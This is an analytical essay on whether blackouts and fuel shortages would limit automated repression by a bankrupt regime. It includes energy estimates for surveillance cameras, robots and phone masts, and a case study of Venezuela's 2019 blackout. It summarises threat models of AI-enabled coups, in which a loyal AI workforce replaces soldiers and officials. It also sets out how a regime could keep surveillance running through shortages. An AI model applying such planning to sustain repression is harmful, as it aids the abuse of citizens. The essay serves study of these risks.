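# Blackouts and fuel shortages as a limit on machine-based repression

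## Why machines might free a bankrupt government from its payroll, and what they need instead

Machine-based coercion is the use of cameras, phone tracking, computing, drones and robots to watch, identify and stop people, with few human agents. Governments have so far needed many agents for this work, and agents expect wages. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that if a ruler replaced police and soldiers with machines, the regime would no longer fall when the money for wages ran out. One reply, the power constraint, is that machines run on electricity and fuel, which bankrupt states often lack, so they would stop at about the moment the ruler needed them. Whether it holds depends on practical details such as diesel deliveries and which power line feeds which police station.

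### How unpaid soldiers bring down a ruler

A fiscal crisis is a state's inability to pay for wages, imports and debts. The political scientist Eva Bellin writes in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004) that security forces disintegrate from within when a government can no longer pay its recruits or guarantee arms and ammunition. During prolonged fiscal crises in many African states around 1990, soldiers went without pay, equipment decayed, and opponents found room to press for democracy. Defection, meaning that soldiers or police refuse orders, desert or change sides, also encourages more defection. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview with Tom Davidson (2025), Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, summarises Naunihal Singh's book on coups, *Seizing Power*, as saying that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so each one acts on what the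 others seem likely to do. If a few soldiers leave their posts over missed pay, the rest can presumably start making the same calculation.

Financial crises do not reliably bring down autocracies, though. Pavlova (2021), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Financial Crises*, looked at autocracies in 113 countries between 1960 and 2010 and found that only 18 per cent of financial crises coincided with the fall of the regime. That figure includes currency and banking crises in which the treasury may still have paid the police, so it probably understates the danger of missed wages. Still, Robert Mugabe ruled Zimbabwe through years of depression after a default in 1999. Such regimes survive partly because a state short of money can "pay itself first", as Bellin puts it. Egypt agreed with the International Monetary Fund to cut subsidies on basic goods by 14 per cent and raised its military budget by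 22 per cent in the same year. Algeria's civil war ravaged the economy, but the government always paid the army, using income from oil and gas.

Bellin also separates the will to repress from the capacity to do it. In 1979, Iran's army still had the physical means to crush the protests against the shah, but many soldiers refused to shoot, others deserted or mutinied, and the chief of staff declared the army neutral. In Benin in 1989, President Kérékou's regime had the will but lacked the means. Automation deals only with the failure of will, because a robot that obeys its owner won't refuse to shoot but still needs a charged battery.

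### The argument that automation removes the check

Heather Roff made the payroll argument in a 2016 essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Her starting point is a standard theory of political survival, in which a leader stays in office by supplying goods to a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps the leader there. Roff asks what happens if the leader can cheaply oppress those people instead of rewarding them. She argues that autonomous weapons, linked to systems that track movements, online activity and faces, would make that possible. A leader who could control the coalition this way would "not need to pay them rents", meaning the money, status and favours that keep human enforcers content.

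Roff concedes the objection that leaders need bureaucracies and institutions, and that the people who staff them want something in return for their support. She replies that every system of terror so far has relied on corruptible and fickle human beings to carry out the violence. A ruler has most to fear from the dissatisfaction of the people who hold the guns, and machines would replace them.

That answer gives a reason to think that a ruler could stop paying the people who do the violence, but not the people who repair the weapons, keep the servers running and drive the fuel trucks. Roff does not claim that the method would always work. She expects survival to depend on the type of regime, its technology and its access to free resources and foreign aid.

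A reader's comment under the essay describes a nearer-term version, in which riot-control robots still need remote human supervision. There could be fewer operators than the police they replaced, and digital records would make them easier to supervise. A few armed loyalists could watch over many unarmed operators in a small number of buildings. The smaller payroll might be all that a bankrupt government needs, since a treasury that cannot pay a hundred thousand police may well be able to pay five thousand operators. But the buildings and their links to the robots need electricity.

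Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument further in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). To hold power, they write, even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. An AI workforce loyal to one person could replace all of them, and strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing. They have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts and controls robots able to fully replace soldiers and manual labourers, which they placed far beyond the systems of April 2025. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A government that bought its robots in good years would already have paid the purchase price when a crisis came, whereas it would still owe wages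 every month.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which security forces tie a government to its people. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, because the forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers or whole units can also refuse an order. Automation weakens both ties, even if governments adopt it only for efficiency or to keep up with rivals. The paper draws a comparison with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Rentier states still spend money on the loyalty of their armies, an expense that a fully automated force would remove.

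It is uncertain how far machines will replace government personnel. Von Knebel (2026) writes in *Tearing at the Seams?* that drones are unlikely to replace military personnel entirely in the near term but will still reduce a government's reliance on its citizens.

### The power constraint in four premises

If blackouts and fuel shortages limit machine-based repression, a bankrupt ruler who no longer has to meet a payroll is still constrained. This limit holds only if four conditions are all met.

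1. Fiscal crises cut a country's electricity and fuel. Governments that default, or stop paying wages, while the lights stay on would count against this. The statistical support is thin. Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Costs of Sovereign Default*, compared defaulting countries with a weighted blend of similar countries that had not defaulted, and reported in a draft that access to energy fell after default. Their measure was total energy use from every source, which would fall in any deep recession as factories closed. A later version by Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Reinhart covers 221 defaults and does not list energy among its main outcomes.

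2. The machines depend on that electricity and fuel. A camera network that ran through a long blackout on its own batteries and solar panels would be evidence against this. So would a security system whose needs were so small that even a bankrupt state could easily cover them.

3. The regime cannot reserve enough for itself. Priority supply means electricity or fuel that a government keeps for chosen users while it cuts off others. This premise looks the most doubtful from the start, because a state that pays its soldiers first will probably fuel its drones first as well. It fails wherever police stations, barracks and phone masts stay on while the districts around them go dark, and Venezuela's selective rationing in 2019 is an obvious place to look.

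4. Human forces would have lasted longer. Police officers need patrol cars, radios and food, and the African armies that Bellin describes lost their equipment along with their pay. If the shortage that blinds the cameras also strands the patrol cars, the ruler has lost nothing by automating. Evidence against this premise would be human forces that fell apart before the power failed, or that could not move without fuel. In its favour, a soldier can walk to a square in the dark with a rifle, and may do so for some weeks on a promise of back pay.

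All four premises depend on timing, since a blackout that comes a year after the uprising doesn't help the protesters. The argument also needs all four to be true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all four would hold about 24 per cent of the time. They are not independent, since a country too poor to import fuel also has less to set aside for its police, so the real figure could be a good deal higher. But someone who finds each premise plausible can still reasonably doubt that all four hold.

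### How a lack of money becomes a lack of power

Bankruptcy causes blackouts most quickly by cutting off fuel. Many countries burn imported oil or gas in their power stations and pay for it in foreign currency, usually dollars. When the central bank runs out of dollars, suppliers demand cash before they unload, and working power stations stand idle for lack of fuel. Petrol and diesel come through the same ports and must be bought with the same dollars, so backup generators run short of fuel at the same time.

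Neglected maintenance does its damage more slowly. Turbines and transformers need regular overhauls, often with foreign parts and foreign engineers. A utility that puts off an overhaul saves money immediately and may notice no difference for several years. Then old units break down more often, and the operator runs the remaining ones harder to compensate.

Both problems often start with a price set below cost. Suppose a state utility spends 15 cents to produce and deliver a kilowatt-hour, charges households 5, and relies on the treasury for the other 10. When the treasury can no longer cover the gap, the utility stops paying its fuel suppliers and maintenance crews, and it loses more money with each unit it sells. Raising the price would help, but a sudden increase can set off the protests the ruler fears. Outages also close businesses, which reduces the tax revenue that paid for the subsidy.

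Bankruptcy and shortages do not always occur together. A government that defaults on its debts can keep the power on if the country generates electricity from its own rivers, coal or gas, at least until neglected equipment fails. Drought, war, sanctions or mismanagement can cause shortages even in a state that still pays its police on time.

### Rationing and grid collapse

A power grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use equal to a million watts. If customers want 10,000 MW and the power stations can produce only 8,000, the operator has to disconnect a fifth of the demand. Under power rationing, or load shedding, the operator does this on a schedule, cutting off one district for a few hours and then another. Because people decide where the cuts fall, a government can exempt police headquarters.

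Which sites a government can spare from power cuts depends on how they are wired. Operators usually switch off whole local lines, so everything on a line loses power together. A headquarters or data centre is in one place and can have its own protected line. Street cameras and base stations (the masts and equipment that connect mobile phones to the network) are spread across the city, on the same lines as everyone else. To keep them running, a government must either leave the surrounding streets connected too or give each site its own batteries or generator.

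Grid collapse is the unplanned shutdown of the whole network. It typically begins when a large power station or transmission line suddenly fails. The remaining generators slow down under the extra load, and if operators and automatic switches do not cut demand quickly enough, protective devices disconnect one generator after another to prevent damage. Restoring the grid takes hours or days. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can start, so engineers begin with the few that can start alone, often hydroelectric dams. They then reconnect lines and customers in small steps, because a misjudged step can bring the whole grid down again.

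During a grid collapse, a place on the protected list does not help, because there is no power to allocate. A site runs until its batteries are empty, and after that only as long as someone brings diesel for the generator. A regime could therefore keep its cameras on through years of rationing and still lose them within hours of a collapse.

### What police forces have automated by late 2026

No government is known to run a robotic police force. Most of what police and armies have automated is surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces the design and use of six AI systems in six countries, including number-plate readers in the United States, vans with live facial recognition in Britain, and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on people in Xinjiang and flags some of them for the police. Such systems produce a name, a location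 or an alert, and a person then has to act on it. That person may not be much of a safeguard, because Sania and her co-authors found that users often complied so poorly with the rules that human oversight meant little. A ruler can therefore remove an officer's independent judgement, which is half of the payroll argument, and still have to pay the officer.

The robots now on the street do less than their appearance suggests. In Hangzhou, in eastern China, the company SUPCON has had 15 wheeled robots on traffic duty since May 2026. Each weighs 98 kilograms, moves between preset positions from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and tells e-bike riders to wear a helmet. They carry no gun and cannot make arrests, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report. SUPCON says it has nearly 50 in about eight cities and expects close to 200 by the end of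 the year. Human officers still handle enforcement, as Popa notes in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). Another company's humanoid robot patrolled at the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November, where its tasks were monitoring, giving warnings and answering questions, according to Zhang's *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*. Singapore plans to deploy humanoid robots alongside its police and rescue officers by 2028 for dangerous and routine work, as Sun reports in *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (2026).

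Evidence from countries that have run out of power therefore tests some parts of the argument better than others. The evidence on surveillance is fairly direct, because a more automated regime would use the same kinds of cameras and phone networks that failed or kept working in past blackouts. The evidence on stopping people is less direct, because it comes from patrol cars and the officers who drive them. A patrol car without petrol is a reasonable stand-in for a robot without a charge, but the car's officers can still work on foot.

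## How much electricity and fuel a machine-based security force would use

Even a bankrupt state could power its machines if they needed very little electricity. The rough estimate here is for an imagined country of ten million people, whose government owns 50,000 networked cameras, 5,000 four-legged robots, 2,000 small drones and a data centre, and tracks phones through 3,000 base stations. These quantities are guesses. The figures for energy use per camera, base station and robot come from manufacturers and phone operators, while those for the data centre, drones and police vehicles are round-number assumptions.

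### Cameras, phone masts and computing

Surveillance cameras use very little electricity. The Chinese manufacturer Hikvision rates one ordinary fixed camera at no more than 10.5 watts when the network cable also supplies its power. A ceiling camera with more AI built in needs up to 16.5 watts, according to Hikvision's *iDS-2CD7587G2-ZHS/RC 8MP DarkfighterS DeepinView PTRZ Dome Camera* (2026). Fifty thousand of these ceiling cameras would draw about 0.8 MW, as much as about 300 electric kettles. That figure is a maximum, since the rating has to cover the camera's heater.

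The phone network uses far more electricity. *Rural renewal* (Hatt and Kolta 2024), a report for the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, puts the worldwide average at about 5 kilowatts (kW) per base station. Many sites in poorer countries use less. Among the African operators surveyed, only 12 per cent of sites needed more than 5 kW at peak, and about a quarter needed 2 kW or less. So 3,000 base stations would draw 15 megawatts at the world average and 6 megawatts at 2 kW each.

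Two checks suggest that these numbers are about right. In the African sample, 168,000 sites served 736 million subscribers, or 2,300 sites for ten million people, so 3,000 is a little high for a poor country. Hatt and Kolta estimate that the world's mobile networks used 168 billion kilowatt-hours in 2022. An equal share for ten million people would be a constant 24 MW, and a country near bankruptcy probably uses less.

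Masts are also useless to the police without the core of the network, the computers that route calls and track which mast each phone is using. In a 2026 survey of 118 networks, which Hatt presents in *Energy and Towers Efficiency Benchmark*, radio equipment used 87 per cent of the energy, and the core and its data centres used 11 per cent. At that ratio, the core for 15 MW of masts would need about 2 MW.

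The government's own data centre is the hardest item to estimate, because its size depends on what the government wants to know. If each AI chip uses 2 kW, including its share of the server, storage and cooling, a 10 MW data centre can run 5,000 chips, or one for every ten cameras. A 100 MW data centre could run one chip per camera, which would allow much heavier analysis of every video feed. A government that only wants to match faces and number plates against a list might need much less than 10 MW, since the cameras can do some of that work themselves.

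### Robots and drones

A police robot's energy use has to be estimated from a commercial machine. Spot, a four-legged robot weighing 34 kilograms, carries a 564 watt-hour battery that lasts about 90 minutes in typical use, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*. Walking for eight hours a day would take 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and five or six charges. A fleet of 5,000 would draw an average of about 0.6 megawatts (MW) over the day. A robot strong enough to hold a struggling person would be heavier, but even if each one used ten times as much energy, the fleet would need only 6 MW.

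Battery life and charging time limit these robots more than the amount of electricity they use. If each robot walks eight hours a day, a fleet of 5,000 has about 1,700 on the street at any moment. If each one also powers extra equipment, such as a loudspeaker or a better radio, the battery lasts about an hour and the number drops to 1,100. A full charge takes two hours at 25°C and three and a half hours at 35°C, so a robot that always charges fully can walk for only about seven hours in total on a hot day. Staff could swap in charged batteries, but a ruler who automates to reduce staff will not want to employ many people to do that.

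At its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, Spot covers less than 9 kilometres in the 90 minutes it can walk on one charge. It therefore cannot go much more than 4 kilometres from its charger and return, and a trip that long would leave no time to do anything there. It can stand with its motors off for three hours. A robot that walks for 15 minutes each way could therefore watch a square for about two hours, so a government needs chargers within a kilometre or two of every place it wants to watch.

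The robot's charging station needs mains power, shelter, a fixed mounting and light, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Dock* (2020). The light is presumably needed because the robot finds its dock by looking for a printed marker. Each dock supplies up to about 700 watts. If a blackout drained the whole fleet and every robot started charging when the power returned, 5,000 docks would draw 3.5 MW, more than five times the daily average. But if the docks were spread across a hundred buildings, with 50 in each, each building would need only 35 kW, which a modest diesel generator can supply.

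The drones would add very little to the force's electricity use. A small camera drone typically carries a battery of around 80 watt-hours and flies for about 40 minutes in good weather. One kilowatt-hour a day is enough for 12 flights, or eight hours in the air, and 2,000 drones flying that much would average less than 0.1 MW. The police would need about three drones to keep one continuously over a crowd, since recharging takes longer than the flight.

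### The total, and how it compares with a failing grid

The lean estimate in the table uses ordinary cameras and small base stations. The central estimate uses AI cameras and average-sized base stations.

| Equipment | Lean estimate (MW) | Central estimate (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 cameras, at 10.5 or 16.5 watts | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3,000 base stations, at 2 or 5 kW | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Core of the phone network | 0.8 | 1.9 |
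| Data centre | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5,000 robots, at 3 kWh a day | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 drones, at 1 kWh a day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **18.0** | **28.4** |

These totals are small even compared with the electricity available during a shortage in Cuba, a country of roughly ten million people. On 5 July 2026 the state utility could guarantee only 1,000 MW for the evening peak, against demand of about 3,200 MW, according to Diario de Cuba's *Con nueve de las 16 plantas térmicas cubanas sin operar* (2026). The central estimate is less than 3 per cent of that guaranteed supply, and the lean estimate is less than 2 per cent. A government that can choose who gets power could run the whole system during the worst shortage in the country's records without most households noticing.

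A 100 MW data centre raises the total to about 118 MW, or 12 per cent of Cuba's remaining supply. Taking that much would mean longer power cuts for many people, and possibly for hospitals and water pumps. But a data centre is a single site, which a government can build next to a power station, and its operators can switch off less urgent work. For instance, they might suspend the routine analysis of traffic but keep the search for protest leaders running.

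So the amount of electricity a machine-based force needs is a weak constraint on it, at least during rationing. Power becomes more of a problem when the whole grid fails, because each site then depends on its own backup supply. Cuba's whole network went down on 6 July, the day after that forecast, in the third nationwide blackout of the year, according to The Straits Times' *‘Agony’ in Cuba amid third nationwide blackout in six months* (2026).

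### Running everything on diesel

The Alaska Energy Authority's *Statistical Report of the Power Cost Equalization Program* (2021) covers about 190 remote communities, whose utilities generated 388 million kWh from 28.2 million gallons of diesel in a year, or 0.275 litres per kWh. At this rate, the central estimate of about 680 megawatt-hours a day would require 187,000 litres of diesel a day, or a little over six tankers of 30,000 litres each. The lean system would need about 119,000 litres. With the 100 MW data centre, daily fuel use would be 780,000 litres, or 26 tankers.

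Small generators burn more fuel per kWh than this, especially when they run well below capacity. Figures in Hart Fueling's *Diesel Generator Fuel Consumption Chart* (2025), from an American fuel supplier, imply about 0.27 litres per kWh for a 2,000 kW generator at full load and 0.45 for a 20 kW generator at quarter load. A phone mast that draws 5 kW from a 20 kW generator keeps it at quarter load all day.

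Real masts seem to burn even more diesel. According to Hatt and Kolta, an average tower that runs on diesel around the clock and carries one phone company's equipment uses 28,000 litres a year, or 77 litres a day. Three thousand such towers would use 230,000 litres a day, more than twice what it would take to generate the same 15 MW at the Alaskan rate. With that figure, the central estimate rises to about 320,000 litres a day.

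Getting fuel to the towers may be harder than buying it. Remote towers need a visit as often as every ten days for fuel and filters. At that rate, 3,000 towers would need 300 deliveries a day, each of nearly 800 litres, on roads that protesters may have blocked. Tower companies told researchers that thieves take up to 30 per cent of their diesel. That estimate comes from ordinary times, and theft is unlikely to fall when drivers are queuing for days at petrol stations. A 10 MW data centre, by contrast, needs a couple of tankers a day, delivered to one guarded gate.

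Many masts could not use the diesel even if it arrived, because they have no generator. In the 2026 survey, Hatt found batteries at 86 per cent of sites, a diesel generator at 50 per cent and solar panels or other renewable sources at 9 per cent. If the imagined country matched those averages, about half of its masts would stop working once their batteries ran down, except for the few with their own solar power. Street cameras are even more vulnerable to power cuts, because there are 50,000 of them and each depends on cables and network switches that also need power. A camera with a good battery will keep filming after the switch on its street loses power, but it will not be able to send the footage to headquarters.

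A government in trouble would probably stop watching part of the country. About 40 per cent of African base stations are in dense urban centres, according to Hatt and Kolta, and cities are where large crowds can threaten a government. Keeping 1,200 urban masts on diesel would take 92,000 litres and perhaps 120 deliveries a day over short distances, which most armies could manage. The countryside would go unwatched, but a ruler whose immediate worry is the capital may accept that.

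### What a human force burns

Human police use fuel too. Suppose the same country relied on 40,000 police and soldiers with 4,000 patrol cars, 500 trucks and 100 armoured vehicles:

- A patrol car that drives 150 kilometres a day at 12 litres per 100 kilometres burns 18 litres, so the cars need 72,000 litres a day.
- A truck that drives 100 kilometres at 30 litres per 100 kilometres burns 30 litres, which makes 15,000 litres for the trucks.
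- An armoured vehicle that drives 50 kilometres at 60 litres per 100 kilometres also burns 30 litres, or 3,000 litres for all of them.

The total is 90,000 litres of fuel a day. Halving the distance driven would halve that total, so it is useful only for a rough comparison.

If the grid were completely down, the machines in the central estimate would burn about three and a half times as much fuel as the human force. But the machines need diesel only during power cuts, while patrol cars need petrol or diesel every day. The two forces would use the same amount of fuel if the power were off for about seven hours a day, and the machines would use less if the cuts were shorter. A government that could not pay for fuel imports but had working hydroelectric dams might therefore do better with robots than with patrol cars.

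This comparison also counts all of the phone network's energy use as the machines', which is debatable. A government with human police would want working phones too, and phone companies pay for much of the fuel. Excluding the network, the cameras, data centre, robots and drones need 11.5 MW. Efficient generators would burn 76,000 litres of fuel a day to supply that, somewhat less than the 90,000 that the human force burns. An automated force would still need some vehicles, though, to carry robots to districts beyond walking range and to bring technicians and fuel to the sites. If it kept a quarter of the human force's fleet, it would burn about another 22,500 litres a day.

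The better argument for the power constraint, then, is that police officers can still do some of their work when supplies run out altogether and robots cannot, not that machines use a lot of fuel and officers do not. An officer needs perhaps 2,600 kilocalories of food a day, which is about 3 kWh, the same as one robot's daily use in the estimate, but the food can come by cart from a nearby farm. Officers without fuel can no longer gather quickly at one square, but they can still guard the building they are in. A robot without power can do nothing and has to be carried back.

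### Which tasks survive without a data centre

How badly an outage hurts a surveillance system depends on where the computing takes place. A recent Hikvision AI camera can, on its own, detect 120 faces at once, read number plates and compare faces with up to 150,000 stored in its memory. It records to a memory card of up to one terabyte, enough for nearly six days of video at its highest data rate and for weeks at lower ones.

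In a country of ten million, 150,000 faces are 1.5 per cent of the population. That is enough to include every known activist and probably everyone the police have ever arrested at a protest. The camera could not identify a passer-by who has never been in trouble, so the police would need to search the national identity database for that person.

If the camera has power but no connection, it can still recognise a wanted person, but it cannot alert a patrol in time. The recording stays on the camera's card, and the camera can fill gaps in the central archive when the connection returns. Police could then identify people who marched during the outage and arrest them weeks later. Delayed identification would not help police disperse a protest already under way, but it may be enough for a ruler who wants to frighten people out of the next one.

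Other tasks depend on computers elsewhere. Following one person across a city means comparing footage from many cameras, and Hikvision's AcuSeek function, which searches footage for a particular person or vehicle, requires a separate recorder or server. Combining video with phone records, bank payments and police files requires the records to be in one place or at least connected. China's platform in Xinjiang combines several kinds of data in this way. Using an AI model to read large numbers of intercepted messages has the same requirement.

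A government that expected blackouts could put a server in each police station instead of relying on one large data centre. Each server could run on the station's generator and search the footage from a few hundred nearby cameras, as long as the network connecting it to the cameras had power. If the links between stations failed, the government could no longer follow people from one district to another, but each station could still watch its own streets.

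An operator can locate a phone only if the phone has some charge and both a nearby mast and the core network are working. In a long blackout, people's phone batteries run flat, and the police lose track of them even where masts still have diesel for their generators. But protesters also lose the easiest way to tell each other where to go, so it isn't obvious which side suffers more.

Robots depend on a network for some tasks but not others. Boston Dynamics' Spot avoids obstacles using onboard cameras with a depth range of about 2 metres, so it needs no data centre for this. New instructions have to reach it by radio, however, and the company lists only WiFi and Ethernet as standard connections. A longer-range radio would presumably count as extra equipment, and powering extra equipment cuts the battery life from about 90 minutes to an hour. During a network failure, such a robot could continue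 a planned patrol but would not receive reports of a crowd forming three streets away.

A government could reduce its robots' dependence on a network by loading each one in advance with a list of wanted faces and rules for what to do when it finds a match. The robots would then need electricity but no network. But officers at headquarters could not correct a mistaken identification or call off an attack while the link was down. A ruler who had automated the police for fear that officers would disobey might hesitate to send out armed machines that nobody could contact.

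## Venezuela, 2019: a week of blackout and selective power rationing

Venezuela's electricity grid failed in March 2019, while the government was struggling to stay in power. The economy had shrunk by more than 70 per cent since 2013, and prices had risen by over 1,600,000 per cent in 2018, according to *Autocrats in crisis mode* (Morales-Arilla, 2025). In January Juan Guaidó, the speaker of the opposition-led legislature, took an oath as interim president, arguing that the country had no lawfully elected president. The United States and most of the European Union recognised him in place of Nicolás Maduro. By the end of that month, traders on a prediction market put Maduro's chance of staying in office through the year at 35 per cent, down from 80 per cent three weeks earlier.

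The grid collapsed on 7 March, leaving most people without mains electricity for about five days. The regime also had to manage largely without it. In April the government began to ration the available power, which let it choose whom to supply.

### One dam and three power lines

Most of Venezuela's electricity comes from dams on the lower Caroní river in the south-east, above all Guri, with an installed capacity of about 10,300 MW. The big cities lie hundreds of kilometres away in the north and west. Molina Guzmán (2019) estimated in *Análisis de falla del sistema eléctrico nacional* that hydroelectric dams supplied about 85 per cent of the country's power by 2019, up from 64 per cent in 2013. The share rose because gas and diesel power stations had stopped working. In the western state of Zulia only 395 MW of 2,918 MW was available, and in the central region 2,400 MW of 10,360 MW. The state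 oil company also produced too little fuel for the units that could still run.

Molina Guzmán, who directed the school of electrical engineering at the Central University of Venezuela, wrote five days after the failure and had not inspected the equipment. He presumed that a fire near the Malena substation overheated the three 765-kilovolt lines that carry Guri's power towards the cities, and that protective devices then disconnected them. With far less load, Guri's turbines sped up. Control systems took generators offline to bring the frequency down, but the lost load was too large, perhaps 7,000 to 8,000 MW, and the operators had to shut down the whole plant. Two other dams on the river then went offline, followed by the thermal power stations, which were synchronized with Guri. Local experts whom Morales-Arilla cites put the fire near San Gerónimo, at the other end of the line from Malena,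 but this makes little difference to the rest of the sequence.

Molina Guzmán thought engineers with spare parts, working communications and trained staff could have restored power to the whole country in four to six hours. Parts of Zulia were still dark after more than 100 hours. He offered two possible reasons. If the fire had badly damaged Malena, only the 400-kilovolt lines were left, and they could carry only 15 to 20 per cent of the dams' output to the centre and west. If operators exceeded that limit, any disturbance could knock the lines out. If the turbines had been wrecked by spinning too fast, repairs could take one to three years.

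Either problem would help explain why the grid kept failing. El Comercio (2019) reported that several states regained power after more than 30 hours, then lost it again around midday on 9 March. By 13 March most of Caracas had electricity, but large areas of five western states still did not, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Nicolás Maduro pidió a los venezolanos "prepararse para lo peor"*. A brushfire at a Guri substation started another blackout on 25 March. Engineers restored power to most of the capital the next day, but a large transformer exploded before dawn on the 27th, according to Argus Media's *Venezuela blackout cuts oil flow, mutes protests* (2019).

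NetBlocks (2019), an organisation that monitors internet access, tracked the failures by mapping which of the country's internet addresses were still reachable. On 9 March, it found 96 per cent of the country's telecommunications infrastructure offline. The table lists its measurements in order. *Venezuela's Man-Made Power Outage*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the figure for 12 March, and Freedom House (2019) gives the one for 10 April.

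| Local date and time | Share of the network online |
|---|---|
| 8 March, lowest point | 2% |
| 8 March, 4 p.m. | 20% |
| 9 March, from 11.40 a.m. | 4% |
| 12 March, after 119 hours | 63% |
| 29 March, 7.10 p.m. | 10% |
| 31 March, just after midnight | 33% |
| 31 March, from 9.20 a.m. | 15% |
| 10 April | 10% |

These figures cover the public internet, so they would not show whether a closed police network with its own cables and generators was working.

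### Sabotage, neglect and sanctions

Maduro blamed the United States, alleging cyberattacks, electromagnetic attacks on the transmission lines, physical attacks on installations, and arson, according to González Martín's *La guerra eléctrica de Maduro, mentiras y verdades*. His government gave no evidence, according to CSIS. Guaidó, an engineer by training, replied that a cyberattack was impossible because the control system was analogue, as ALnavío's *Así se vive y se sufre en Venezuela* reported. Both men had an equal interest in blaming their opponents. An association of Venezuelan engineers also traced the failure to a fire, according to El Venezolano Houston's *El apagón registrado en Venezuela es el más largo de su historia*.

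The engineers' account does not exclude sabotage as the trigger, because the fire could have been arson. But arson would not explain why the country took days to recover. Neglect explains that better, because a grid with working thermal stations near its cities could have supplied some of those cities while engineers repaired the lines. CSIS counts more than 18,000 outages in 2017. It also describes a programme of about $5 billion, begun in 2009, whose targets for new capacity shrank while its budget stayed the same. Thousands of skilled workers had emigrated. Guaidó said that contractors had left because nobody paid them.

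The role of sanctions has to be judged mostly from dates. Venezuela entered recession in early 2014, and the United States imposed its first financial sanctions on the state oil company in August 2017, so sanctions cannot account for the first three years of decline. They may well have made it harder to buy parts and fuel afterwards. By June 2018, according to a press report that Molina Guzmán cites, 70 per cent of the thermal units in the central region were out of service. It is hard to say how many of those would have been running without sanctions.

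The exact mix of causes matters less for the power constraint than the result. Venezuela is a fairly clear example of the first premise, that fiscal crises reduce a country's electricity supply. Most of the damage came through years of missed maintenance, in a country with enormous rivers and the world's largest oil reserves.

### Who lost more when the phones went dead

The phone network failed within the first day. NetBlocks recorded some of the last networks going offline 17 hours into the blackout, as generators and batteries ran down and masts shut off. Any police unit that tracked people through public masts would have lost the ability to do so at about the same time.

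The opposition lost more than the government did. Guaidó had used social media to call people onto the streets on 9 March, when some of the largest protests of the year were due. The state internet provider had blocked YouTube for 20 hours. Reports from just before the second collapse described police using force against the crowds, although much of the country had been without power for nearly two days. The police could evidently still gather, find a demonstration and confront it. On 27 March Guaidó spoke at a modest rally in Caracas and called for more protests three days later. Argus Media reported that most Venezuelans could not see or hear him because they had neither electricity nor internet.

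Maduro had other ways to reach people. On 11 March he invited armed civilian groups on national television to "take action" in defence of his revolution, according to CSIS. Many of his supporters can't have seen the broadcast live. Two days later he advised families to keep a battery-powered radio to stay informed. A government can keep a radio station's one transmitter and one generator running far more easily than thousands of phone masts.

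The armed groups, known as *colectivos*, needed little instruction or equipment. Crónica Uno reported that armed civilians killed four people during protests over the blackout, though it is unclear whether Maduro's appeal led to any of the killings. The intelligence service also kept making arrests, which don't require a camera network when agents already know where someone lives. That week it detained Luis Carlos Díaz, a well-known journalist, and released him the next day after international pressure.

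The government lost control of ordinary crime. On 9 and 10 March, crowds in Caracas broke into a supermarket warehouse and two shopping centres, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Caracas Stopped at the Edge of Mayhem… For Now* (2019). At least 21 people died in hospitals because of the power cuts. Axios's *Power outages across Venezuela have left Maduro wobbling* (2019) predicted that Maduro would be held to account for failing to protect the grid. But the looters weren't trying to overthrow him, and he could stay in power despite the looting if the army stayed loyal.

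Morales-Arilla's data suggest that the loss of communications may have protected the government for a few weeks. In March, political protests and deaths from repression fell, while protests about water and electricity rose. Political protests and deaths rose again in April. People with dead phones may have been able to complain about the blackout in their own street but not to organise a national movement, or they may have been busy looking for water. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

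### The cameras and the identity-card database

Venezuela had a national camera system, VEN911, long before the blackout. In 2013 the government announced $1.2 billion for 30,000 cameras in sixteen cities, to be built with a Chinese state company. Azpúrua and Puyosa (2026), in *Watch the Watchers*, report that VEN911's commander counted only 3,920 working cameras in June 2025. The interior minister put the number at about 7,000 that December. The system can probably exchange data with the database behind the "homeland card", an identity card that people need for welfare payments. The government hired the Chinese company ZTE for $70 million to build that database and a payment system, according to the OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region*.

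Nobody appears to have published an account of whether VEN911 or the card database kept working in March 2019. This is a serious gap because these systems were the closest thing the Venezuelan state had to machine-based coercion.

知道创宇404实验室's *ZoomEye网络空间测绘* (2019), a report by the Chinese security company Knownsec, provides indirect evidence. Between 9 and 12 March, the company's search engine, which scans the internet for devices that respond, logged about 450 records from Venezuela, 250 of them in the capital, compared with more than three million in its full index for the country. The devices included routers, Windows computers and cameras. The most common home router was absent, and Knownsec inferred that the remaining electricity was going only to the state apparatus.

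Knownsec's scan does not support that inference, because Knownsec did not identify the cameras' owners. Home routers would go offline in any blackout, since few homes have generators, and a camera that stayed online could have belonged to a bank or shop that had one. The scan does show that some cameras in Venezuela still had power and a connection during the worst days, which the NetBlocks figures alone would not have shown.

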